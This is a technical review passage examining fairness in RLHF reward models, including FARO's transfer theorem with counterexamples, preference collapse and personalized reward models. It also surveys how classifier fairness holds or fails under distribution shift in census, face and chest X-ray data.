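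The math results are less consistent. SharedRep-RLHF did much better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. At 5%, its responses beat those of the true-reward policy 25.3% of the time under the minority's scoring rule, compared with 4.9% for MaxMin-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%, and at 20% it won 31.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for SharedRep-RLHF. Mukherjee and colleagues' description of their method as dominant on this measure is therefore true only for the smaller minorities. One possible reason for the reversal is that a shared layer makes the minority's reward model more like the majority's, which helps when the minority has little data but hurts once it has enough. MaxMin-RLHF also did worse at 5% than at 1%, which the amount of data cannot explain, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

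Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. When each group has a separate reward model, the bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. They state that with a shared layer, the bound shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons from all groups. This cannot be true in general, because a group that supplied no comparisons would have arbitrary weights on the shared layer, and no amount of data from other groups would correct them. The proof wrongly treats the error in the estimated weights as the same for every group. Their estimate of how many comparisons max-min training needs relies on the same result, so it is doubtful too.

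Zhong and colleagues' bound accounts for this correctly because it retains the term r²/n, where n is the number of comparisons from the smallest group. With a thousand features and three shared dimensions, sharing can at best reduce the numerator from about 1,000 to 9, plus the logarithmic term. A minority group then needs far fewer comparisons than it would without sharing, but they must still come from that group.

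## Whether a fair reward model gives a fair policy

A fairness certificate for a reward model covers the model's scores but not the policy's responses, which are what users read. Choi and colleagues' Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO, February 2026) trains a reward model under fairness constraints. They present a theorem that a policy tuned on this reward model is at least as fair as one tuned on an ordinary reward model, apart from a small slack. This is the most complete claim so far that fairness carries over from the reward model to the policy. FARO's training can shrink measured gaps, but the theorem fails in a simple case with two groups and two responses, and the published experiments do not test it.

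### Constraints on the reward model

FARO needs a group label, such as gender or race, for each comparison. The label may describe the user or the people mentioned in the prompt. For each group i, training tracks

qᵢ = average of σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over the group's comparisons

where y₁ is the response that the rater preferred. Demographic parity limits how far these average probabilities can differ between groups. For equalized odds, Choi and colleagues compute separate averages for the comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly, whereas the usual definition separates cases by the true outcome. A third constraint, which they call counterfactual fairness, compares groups only within the same level of an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age in a tutoring app.

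FARO compares each group with one reference group to avoid checking every pair. If every group's average is within 0.05 of the reference group's, the averages of any two groups are within 0.10 of each other.

Training uses a Lagrangian, a standard way of building constraints into an objective:

preference loss + λ₁ × (violation of constraint 1) + λ₂ × (violation of constraint 2) + …

Each λ is a penalty that starts at zero. In every round, the algorithm trains the reward model with the current penalties, then raises the penalty on each constraint the model still violates and lowers the others. After T rounds, it averages the parameters from all rounds.

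The certificate states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in the population exceeds the chosen tolerance by no more than the sum of

- ρ, the error from imperfect training within each round
- a term proportional to R/√T, ignoring logarithms, where R is the highest penalty allowed
- a term proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the number of comparisons from the smallest group.

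More computing shrinks the first two, but only more data from the smallest group shrinks the last.

The proof has weak points. It relies on convexity, which neural networks lack, to show that the averaged model meets the constraints. FARO also restarts from random parameters in every round, so the average may blend unrelated networks into one that predicts badly. The last term has the form of Hoeffding's margin for a model fixed in advance, and does not appear to account for the search through many possible reward models.

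Even if the certificate holds, equal average probabilities do not ensure equal accuracy. Suppose the reward model gives a probability of 0.55 to every choice group A made, so it ranks all of that group's pairs correctly. If it gives 0.65 to half of group B's choices and 0.45 to the other half, the average is again 0.55, but the model ranks only half of group B's pairs correctly. This example contradicts Choi and colleagues' claim that their measure is an upper bound on the gap in actual rankings.

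The constraints do work on an ordinary classification task. On US census data about employment, an unconstrained classifier had a demographic parity gap of 0.037, compared with 0.007 for FARO. FARO was also slightly more accurate, at 88.9% compared with 87.7%.

### How far tuning can widen a gap

Choi and colleagues next bound how much unfairness tuning can add:

Δ(tuned policy) ≤ Δ(starting model) + √(2 × KL)

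Here Δ is the fairness gap and KL is the tuned policy's divergence from the starting model. The bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). The gap is the difference between two groups' rates, and each rate can move by that much in opposite directions, so the gap can change by at most √(2 × KL).

A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information once the divergence reaches 0.5 nats. By the usual formula, best-of-n sampling passes that point at n = 4. The bound is least useful for aggressive tuning with a very small β, because the divergence is then usually large, although Choi and colleagues describe it as a safeguard even in that case.

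The gap between groups can come close to the limit set by the inequality. Suppose half of a model's responses please only group A and the other half please only group B, so each group is satisfied half the time. If a reward model that always scores A's kind higher is then used to pick the best of four responses, group B gets what it wants only when all four draws are of its kind, which happens 1 time in 16. The gap in satisfaction rises from 0 to 0.875, while the bound, calculated from the true divergence of 0.46 nats, is 0.96.

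The bound can also fail for small groups, because KL is averaged over everyone's prompts. Suppose group B writes 1% of the prompts, and tuning changes only the responses to those. Before tuning, each group is satisfied with half the responses to its own prompts. Afterwards, group B is satisfied with none. The divergence is 0.69 nats on group B's prompts but only 0.0069 on average, so the bound limits the gap between groups to 0.12, when the actual gap is 0.5. The bound is valid when every group judges the policy on the same prompts.

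### Why the transfer theorem fails

The theorem itself states that, for the same starting model and the same β,

Δ(policy tuned on the fair reward) ≤ Δ(policy tuned on the ordinary reward) + ε

where ε is the slack from imperfect training. The proof starts from the formula for the best policy, in which a larger difference between two responses' scores gives the higher-scoring one a greater advantage. Choi and colleagues infer that a smaller gap between groups in the reward model must produce a smaller gap between groups in the policy. That does not follow, because the formula compares responses and the conclusion compares groups. In a draft from November 2025, Choi and colleagues stated the theorem "under standard monotonicity assumptions". The February 2026 version omits this condition, and its proof still asserts the monotonicity without deriving it.

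A counterexample needs only one prompt and two responses. Group A always prefers the first response and group B always prefers the second. Group B supplies three quarters of the comparisons, and the reward model is not given group labels. The starting model writes the first response 90% of the time, and β is 1.

| | Ordinary reward model | Fair reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to group A's choice | 0.25 | 0.50 |
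| Probability given to group B's choice | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gap in the reward model | 0.50 | 0 |
| How often the tuned policy writes the first response | 75% | 90% |
| Gap in how often each group gets its preferred response | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The ordinary reward model matches the pooled data, so it scores the second response higher by log 3, and tuning reduces the odds of the first response from 9:1 to 3:1. Demographic parity forces the fair reward model to score both responses equally, so tuning doesn't change the starting model or its bias toward group A. The fair reward model therefore produces a less fair policy than the ordinary one, even though raters had compared every available response.

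The theorem holds if unfairness in a policy is defined more narrowly. In a version of FARO for direct preference optimization, Choi and colleagues replace the reward with β log(π/π₀), which measures how far tuning has raised or lowered a response's probability. For an optimal policy, the gap in this measure equals the gap in the reward model. The fair policy in the example therefore has no gap by this measure, even though it gives group A what it wants nine times as often as it gives group B what it wants.

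FARO's constraints also place no direct limit on the scores of responses that no rater compared, because they average only over recorded pairs. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of joke 1% of the time, group A loves it, group B hates it, and no rated pair contains it. If the fair reward model scores the joke one point above everything else, tuning with β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the policy produces the joke more than 99% of the time. An ordinary reward model could just as easily make this mistake, but a fair one can make it while meeting every constraint perfectly. The proof does not cover responses outside the data.

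The slack is also too small. It includes the errors that more computation can reduce but omits the term for the smallest group. As stated, the theorem implies that a developer could reduce the slack almost to zero by training for longer, even if one group had supplied only twenty comparisons.

### What the experiments measured

Choi and colleagues trained their reward models on PRISM, a set of human comparisons labeled with the raters' social and demographic characteristics. They tested the models on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. One question describes two people entering a lawyer's office, one carrying papers and the other using a wheelchair, and asks who could not understand the discussion. This context is ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Other questions have disambiguated contexts, which supply enough information to answer. A bias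 score of zero means the answers lean neither toward the stereotype nor against it.

| Model and context | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, ambiguous | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini, ambiguous | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, ambiguous | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
| Gemma-2-2b, disambiguated | −0.811 | −1.010 | −0.822 | −0.965 |
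| Phi-3-Mini, disambiguated | 1.42 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, disambiguated | −0.092 | −0.104 | −0.100 | −0.155 |

Bias in ambiguous contexts fell in all nine cases, and by more than half for Gemma under demographic parity. Gemma's accuracy on those questions hardly changed, going from 63.9% to 63.2%. In disambiguated contexts, Gemma's and Qwen's scores became very slightly more negative. Choi and colleagues count this as an improvement because they treat lower scores as better, but a more negative score indicates more bias against the stereotype.

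These results provide little evidence about the theorem. In the BBQ test, the reward model scored the possible answers and the highest-scoring one counted as the model's answer, so there was no tuned policy. The baseline was the original language model, so some of the improvement could come from training on PRISM rather than from the fairness constraints. The test also measured a different kind of fairness, because the PRISM labels describe the people who made the comparisons, while BBQ measures stereotypes about the people in the questions. A model could avoid every stereotype and still write answers that mostly suit one group of users.

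A second test used HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many social identities. The reward model picked the best of ten responses from the language model, and a separate classifier rated their toxicity. For Gemma, the chosen responses were 19% to 46% as toxic as unselected ones, depending on the constraint. The reductions were much smaller for the other two models, at most 9%. Picking the best of ten defines a policy, but the test measured average toxicity rather than the gap between groups. With ten samples, the drift bound would allow a gap of 1.67, which is too loose to exclude any possible gap.

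Choi and colleagues also varied β for Gemma and plotted unfairness against accuracy on BBQ. They call the trade-off "particularly robust" for β between 0.03 and 0.1, although their earlier draft reported unexpected sensitivity at 0.05. They say this analysis supports the theorem, but it includes no policy tuned on an ordinary reward model.

A direct test of FARO would tune two policies from the same starting model, one on a fair reward model and one on an ordinary one, and ask members of each group to rate the responses. Related work does not make this comparison. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* describes a policy trained on "fair" rewards, but it uses the word to mean that the scores are free of various biases, and it does not compare groups of people. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to give less weight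 to biased reasoning in decisions such as granting bail or a loan.

### Bias from the starting model

In the counterexample, the unfairness came from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examined this effect in general and found that it persists even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. For two responses and β = 1, the formula for the best policy becomes

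odds in the tuned policy = odds in the starting model × odds in people's preferences

Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response and the starting model writes it 90% of the time. Multiplying the starting odds by the preference odds gives 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, so the tuned policy writes it 93% of the time. If only 40% prefer it, the odds are 9 × 2/3 = 6, and the policy still writes it 86% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the starting model almost never writes one of the responses and tuning cannot bring it back. They present preference collapse as a danger to minorities, but the same formula can also favor the response that most people don't prefer, as in the 40% case.

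Lowering β reduces the starting model's influence but exaggerates the majority's preference. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes both responses equally often, a 60–40 split in preferences becomes about 98–2 in the policy. Stopping training early does not remove the bias either, because the objective itself is biased. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same mathematical family also fails to remove it.

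Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, rewards the policy for variety instead of penalizing distance from the starting model. The best policy then produces each response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward, so a 60–40 split in preferences stays 60–40. When they applied the method to all possible text, a small model, OPT-1.3B, produced nonsense, because most strings of words are meaningless and the reward model cannot score them reliably. They therefore limited the method to text that is reasonably likely under the starting model.

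To measure the effect, they sampled two responses to each prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities with the reward model's. Compared with standard tuning, the new method reduced the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, which still leaves a considerable mismatch.

This measure is sensitive to response length. The probability of a specific text shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer, so a model may give one of two responses nearly all the probability just because it is shorter. Xiao and colleagues suggest this may be why the starting model's relative probabilities were so often close to 0 or 1. A view that people can express in thousands of ways might also remain common in the model's output even if each wording is extremely unlikely. The experiment therefore shows a mismatch between probabilities for specific texts, but is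 weaker evidence that a group's opinions disappear.

Preference matching also differs from the fairness guarantees discussed so far. If two groups want opposite responses and make up 60% and 40% of the population, a matching policy satisfies the larger group 60% of the time and the smaller group 40% of the time, whereas a max-min policy would satisfy each half the time. On a factual question that 10% of people get wrong, a matching policy would give the wrong answer 10% of the time.

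### When accurate scores do not improve responses

FARO tries to equalize how well a reward model predicts each group's choices. This helps users only if better prediction leads to better responses. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested that assumption for individual users, whose preferences are harder to learn than those of a group. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models predict personal preferences, even the best model was less than 76% accurate in every subject area.

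Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, which steers a language model without changing its parameters. At each step, the method takes the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), adds the reward model's score to each one's log-probability, and chooses the token with the highest total. The researchers first checked whether this combined score ranked people's preferred responses above the rejected ones. On a dataset of summaries, the reward models' own accuracy poorly predicted how well the combined score did this. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.08 and 0.31 depending on the language model's size.

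On PRISM it was between 0.17 and 0.29. The reward model of one personalized method, VPL, was 9.6 points less accurate than a reward model shared by all users, yet VPL's combined score was more accurate with the two smaller language models and slightly less accurate with the two larger ones. All four differences were within about one standard deviation of VPL's results, although Rezk and colleagues call the result with the smaller models a complete reversal.

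Their most direct test used titles of research papers. The language model received an abstract and had to write the title, which they compared with the author's own. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in words on a scale from 0 to 100. They also calculated how often each method's own reward model preferred its titles to those of the unguided language model. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, the results included:

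| Method | Reward-model accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Win rate by its own reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 45.96 | 99.9% |
| GenARM, a shared model that scores each token | 83.9% | 45.17 | 99.8% |
| MPU-Avg, personalized | 67.3% | 45.92 | 69.9% |
| LoRE, personalized | 65.6% | 45.97 | 73.7% |
| Language model alone | none | 45.46 | none |
| Language model shown relevant examples | none | 48.90 | none |

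The shared reward model was 19 points more accurate than LoRE, but the titles generated with each matched the authors' titles equally well. GenARM's reward model scored the titles it guided higher almost every time, although they were slightly further from the authors' titles than the unguided model's titles were. Showing the language model examples worked better than using any of the reward models.

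This means that a gap in reward-model accuracy between two groups may not affect the responses they receive, and closing the gap may not help the group with lower accuracy. But the evidence comes from only one way of using reward models, and from paper titles, which leave limited room for personal style. Three of the four guided methods in the table scored within 0.05 points of one another and only about half a point above the unguided model, which suggests that their reward models barely changed the text. Reinforcement learning can push a policy much further toward responses that a reward model scores highly, so differences in accuracy between groups could matter more there.

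## What happened when fair classifiers were moved to new settings

FARO's constraints come from work on fair classifiers, where researchers have often trained a model in one setting and measured its fairness in another. Each case in these studies has inputs (such as a chest X-ray), a true label (such as whether the patient has a disease) and a group (such as the patient's age band). Theory predicts which fairness measures survive which changes, but experiments on photographs, hospital records, census data and X-rays show that real moves between settings are seldom as simple as the theory assumes.

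### Changes that leave a fairness measure intact

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, represent a move with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Their simplified graph for diagnosing skin conditions from photographs has three arrows:

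group → condition, group → photograph, condition → photograph

They then add a variable for the setting, such as the clinic. An arrow from the setting to the condition means that the condition is more common in one clinic than in the other, even among patients of the same age and sex. An arrow from the setting to the photograph could mean that the clinics use different cameras, and an arrow to the group could mean that one clinic has older patients.

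Whether a measure changes depends on where these arrows point:

- The demographic parity gap stays the same if the inputs are independent of the setting given the group. In other words, photographs of patients from one group look alike in both clinics.
- The equalized odds gap stays the same if the inputs are independent of the setting given the group and the true label. Here, photographs need to look alike only among patients who share both a group and a condition.

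If a disease becomes more common among older patients and nothing else changes, the classifier flags more of them, so demographic parity breaks. Equalized odds still holds, because sick older patients look the same as before, and so do healthy ones.

Equalized odds can also break while parity holds, if the inputs affect the label rather than the other way round. For example, a bank might predict repayment from applicants' finances. Half of each group has strong finances and half has weak, and the bank approves only the strong applicants. At first, 10% of strong applicants and 50% of weak ones would default on a loan. Layoffs then hit the industry where one group mostly works, and now 30% of that group's strong applicants would default. The bank still approves half of each group, so parity holds. But it now approves 38% of the people in the affected group who would default, up from 17%, while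 the figure for the other group stays at 17%.

| What changes | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes only | Same | Same |
| How common the condition is within a group | Can change | Same |
| What photographs of the same condition look like | Can change | Can change |
| How often people with the same finances repay | Same | Can change |

### How far a change in base rates moves each measure

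A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what happens when base rates change but cases with the same group and label look as they did before. The share of a group that the classifier flags is

base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it flags.

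If both groups have a base rate of 30%, a classifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups flags 34% of each. If group B's base rate rises to 50%, the classifier flags 50% of group B, and the parity gap grows from 0 to 0.16. Equalized odds still holds exactly, because the TPR and FPR have not changed. But a flag in group B is now stronger evidence of the condition, since 90% of the people flagged there have it, up from 79%.

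Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a classifier better than chance in both groups cannot satisfy parity under both the old and the new base rates unless the changes happen to balance:

change in A's base rate × (TPR − FPR in A) = change in B's base rate × (TPR − FPR in B)

A developer can't count on such a coincidence. Parity therefore needs fresh adjustment whenever base rates move unevenly.

### Bounds on the damage

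A developer who can't predict the new setting exactly may still be able to limit how different it will be. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how unfair a fixed classifier could become within such a limit. For two groups whose base rates change, while cases with the same group and label keep the same features, they prove that

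new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

where B₁ and B₂ are the largest changes in each group's base rate that the developer allows for.

If each base rate for the classifier above could move by up to 0.2 in either direction, the bound on the gap is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The gap reaches 0.32 if one base rate rises by 0.2 and the other falls by 0.2. If both rise by 0.2, there is no gap, so the bound can be far above the actual gap. The bound is also larger for better classifiers. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, it would be only 0.08, because a classifier that barely separates positive cases from negative ones predicts positives at nearly the same rate when their proportions change.

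A second bound covers changes in the inputs, with the relation between inputs and labels held fixed. Let ω(x) be how common input x is within a group in the new setting, divided by how common it was in the old one. Then

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + √(β₁(1 − β₁) × variance of ω₁) + √(β₂(1 − β₂) × variance of ω₂)

where β is the share of each group that the classifier flagged in the old setting. Suppose half of a group's cases are complex, and the classifier flags exactly those. If complex cases grow to 75% of the total, ω is 1.5 for them and 0.5 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.25. The group's term in the bound is √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25. The flagged share does in fact rise by 0.25, from 50% to 75%, so the bound is exact here.

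The ratio ω has no finite value for an input that never occurred in the old setting, so this bound gives no information about entirely new kinds of case. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) instead limits the shift by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the old data would have to move to match the new data. This allows for unseen inputs that are close to known ones. One of its tests drew 1,000 records from a credit dataset, trained a classifier, and compared the worst-case estimate of unfairness with the true value on the full dataset. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimate was usually above the true value, as a safe bound should be. But the sample and the full data came from the same population, so this tested sampling error, not a change of setting.

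Chen and colleagues caution against simply adding their bounds for different kinds of shift when several kinds occur at once, as usually happens in the experiments below.

### A new mix of familiar cases

*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a feature irrelevant to the task, such as image size, can change. In a subpopulation shift, the new setting has the same image sizes as the training data but in different proportions. In a domain shift, it has sizes that were absent from the training data.

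They state that fairness survives a subpopulation shift if the classifier satisfies equalized odds separately at every image size. If it is equally accurate for both groups on small images, and likewise on large ones, changing the proportion of small images should not make it less fair.

This also requires both groups to have the same mix of sizes after the move. Suppose the classifier correctly classifies 90% of large images and 60% of small ones in both groups. If 90% of group A's images are large but only 10% of group B's are, its accuracy is 87% for group A and 63% for group B. Checking each kind of case separately therefore protects fairness only when the groups have similar mixes of cases or the classifier is equally accurate on every kind.

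### Where fairness held

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction that equalized odds survives a change in base rates. They trained classifiers on data in which the groups had equal base rates, then evaluated them on data with up to 75% of one group's positive cases removed. They trained one classifier so that its internal features had the same distribution in each group among cases with the same label. Its equalized odds gap was 0.05 before the change and 0.03 after.

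This result is cleaner than a developer should expect from a real deployment. The experiment deleted cases at random, which left the remaining ones looking as they did before, so it satisfied the theory's assumption by design. It still shows that the prediction holds for trained models that meet the fairness condition only approximately.

An and colleagues built a similarly controlled test from computer-generated pictures of solid objects. The classifier had to name each object's shape, with color as the group and size as the irrelevant feature. A classifier trained with a fairness method called Laftr stayed accurate and fair both when the proportion of large objects changed and when the link between color and shape changed, for instance when red objects went from being mostly cubes to mostly capsules. Its accuracy and fairness were poor when it was trained only on small objects and tested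 only on large ones.

The best evidence from real data comes from testing classifiers on later years. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census surveys to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. On nationwide data, an ordinary classifier predicted a high income for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. Adjusting the decision threshold for each group cut this gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. They also trained classifiers on data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness adjustment.

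Ding and colleagues do not explain why fairness was so stable over time. The loan example suggests one explanation. As wages rise, more people with the same education, job and working hours earn above a fixed $50,000 threshold. Rising wages make a classifier from 2014 less accurate but barely change those inputs, so it still predicts a high income for about the same share of each group.

### Where fairness eroded

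When Parikh and colleagues changed the base rates, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 for a classifier trained to give similar scores to both groups overall, and from 0.01 to 0.32 for the classifier that kept its equalized odds. A developer who checked only parity or only equalized odds could misjudge either classifier.

Even a change of test set can have a large effect on measured fairness. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares methods that use large language models to make fair predictions from tabular data. One experiment evaluates the same methods on two test sets from the Adult dataset of US incomes, one demographically balanced and one with natural proportions. Averaged over eight methods, the parity gap was 138.4% larger on the natural test set. The gap in equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that concerns people with a positive label, was 49.7% larger. If balancing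 had changed only the proportions of groups and labels, the equal opportunity gap should have stayed about the same, so something else probably contributed, perhaps noise from small subgroups.

**Moves between US states.** Ding and colleagues also trained classifiers on data from several individual states and tested each one on the other 49. The parity gap varied widely between destination states and could change in either direction. A classifier adjusted to satisfy parity in its training state often violated it in other states. An and colleagues found the same when they trained a fair income classifier on California data and applied it to other states.

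Chen and colleagues used about 1.6 million records from the same census source, with sex as the group. A statistical test suggested that inputs such as race and working hours shifted far more than the income label did between states, but far less than the label did within a state between 2014 and 2018.

Chen and colleagues found that classifiers trained on a state's 2014 data could become less accurate and less fair by 2018. This seems to contradict Ding and colleagues' finding that parity is stable over time, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Ding and colleagues compared racial groups across the country, where local changes can cancel out, whereas Chen and colleagues compared men and women within single states. A developer should probably not treat national stability as evidence about any particular region.

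Chen and colleagues also compared the measured changes with their bounds. For changes over time, the bound was higher than the measured change, as it should be, but of the same order of magnitude. For moves between states, the parity bound was useful only for some decision thresholds.

**Faces from a different source.** An and colleagues trained gender classifiers on one collection of face photographs, UTKFace, and tested them on another, FairFace, with race as the group. They measured unfairness by equalized odds:

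| Training method | Accuracy on UTKFace | Equalized odds gap on UTKFace | Accuracy on FairFace | Equalized odds gap on FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 4.8 points | 74.5% | 9.9 points |
| Laftr | 93.2% | 2.4 points | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
| CFair | 92.5% | 4.8 points | 73.5% | 7.3 points |

Laftr halved the gap in the original setting, but its advantage disappeared on the new photographs. CFair, another fairness method, made almost no difference in the original setting but had the smallest gap on the new photographs. CFair's results varied by about two points between runs, so its lead is uncertain. Even so, a developer who chose between these methods by their fairness in the original setting would have picked Laftr.

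**Skin conditions in another country.** Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 cases from a US service where patients send in photographs of their skin. The model ranked 26 common conditions and an "other" category, and they counted a case as correct if the true condition was in the top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on US test cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

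To find out why, they tested whether the setting directly affected each variable in the causal graph, after reweighting the data so that the variable's own causes matched between countries. The setting affected all three variables. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 rather than 40. Three medical conditions differed in frequency even among patients of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed. Among women over 65 with the same kind of benign growth, for example, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US. The data met neither of the requirements that would have protected parity or equalized odds.

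**Cardiac patients.** In a second study, Schrouff and colleagues used records from one Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. They trained the model on patients from general units and tested it on 10,442 patients from cardiac units. The difference in accuracy between men and women rose from 1 to 2.7 points.

The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and the cardiac units, but the disadvantaged patients were not the same. The model served patients aged 45 to 64 relatively badly in the general units and relatively well in the cardiac units, so the similar gap could be mistaken for a guarantee that held.

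### Where fairness inverted

Schrouff and colleagues then tried to correct the age gap in the hospital model. Using only data from the general units, they adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups.

| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | Similar to cardiac units | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
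| Accuracy gap between age groups | 7 points | 0.8 points | About 7 points | 11.4 points |

The equalized odds correction worked almost perfectly in the general units, where it was made, but it tripled the original model's gap for cardiac patients. A plausible reason is that the correction helps patients aged 45 to 64, whom the original model disadvantaged in the general units but already favored in the cardiac units.

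One failed correction could be due to chance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, with many settings for each. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam, only one of which recorded race. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between groups in the rate at which a model missed disease.

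Fairness training worked in Boston, the original setting. In detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest patients, and some methods closed it with little loss of overall performance. The models with the best overall performance in Boston also tended to perform best elsewhere.

Fairness did not transfer so reliably. For each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere:

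- In eight combinations, the correlation was 0.5 or higher. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have worked very well there.
- In three, it was positive but below 0.5.
- In five, it was negative. For collapsed lungs with patients grouped by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so the fairer models in Boston tended to be the less fair ones elsewhere.

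The model that was fairest in its original setting was therefore often not the fairest in a new one. Models with the best available trade-off between fairness and overall performance in Boston also often no longer had the best trade-off elsewhere.

A model trained on X-rays from Stanford classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 points. In Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

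Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a model when only home data are available. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, the best approach was to pick a model whose internal features revealed little about a patient's group. On average, this led to smaller fairness gaps on outside data than picking the model with the smallest gap at home. They report a p-value below 10⁻⁹³ for this comparison, but their test cannot give such a small value with only 42 settings. They presumably applied it to their 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which reuse the same data, so the p-value greatly overstates the strength of the evidence.

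Later work also casts doubt on the rule. Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found that the early layers of one X-ray model encoded race most weakly but gave the largest differences in performance between groups. Parikh and colleagues found that the effect of hiding group information depends on the data. When they removed half of the positive cases among women from a dataset for detecting fluid in the lungs, hiding group information reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.10 to 0.05. On a Dutch census dataset altered in a similar way, hiding it increased the gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and made the classifier much less accurate. When a condition really is more common in one group, removing all information about the group also removes information about the condition.

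**Cutoff scores.** Some of the instability may come from the cutoff score above which a classifier reports a disease. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. They found no significant racial difference in how well any model ranked patients with a condition above patients without it. But with one cutoff for everyone, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second. Models can therefore rank patients about equally well in every group and still have error gaps whose size depends on the hospital, though the study did not examine fairness training or transfer.

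### What carries over to preference data

For a reward model, the inputs are a prompt and two responses, the label is the rater's choice, and the group is the rater's preference group. Raters read the responses before they choose, so the inputs affect the label, as in the loan example. A prompt shift changes the inputs, and a preference shift changes the label given to the same inputs.

The most reassuring result about classifiers, that equalized odds survives a change in base rates, is of little use here. When raters compare two responses, the label records whether they preferred the first or the second. If the order is random, each label is correct half the time in every group, so there is no base rate to change. The result could still matter for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses, but only if people give more thumbs-up because they see more good responses. If they instead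 rate more generously, the kinds of responses that get a thumbs-up change, and the result no longer applies.

A change in raters' preferences can also affect parity under FARO. A loan classifier that approves the same applicants still satisfies parity if their repayment rate changes, but FARO's version of parity depends on which responses the raters chose. If a group's members reverse a choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.7, the probability of their chosen response becomes 0.3, even though the prompt, responses and model are unchanged.

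The bound for changed inputs carries over better. If preferences and the policy's answers to each prompt stay the same, the reasoning behind Chen and colleagues' second bound also limits the change in a group's value:

change in group value ≤ standard deviation of the value across prompts × standard deviation of ω

In the opening example, policy P was worth 0.8 to group B on everyday prompts and 0.3 on contested ones. When contested prompts grow from 10% to 40% of the total, the two standard deviations are 0.15 and 1, so the bound is 0.15. The value falls by exactly that much, from 0.75 to 0.60. A developer could use this formula to set a limit on prompt shift before release, as long as the new prompts are of kinds already in the data.

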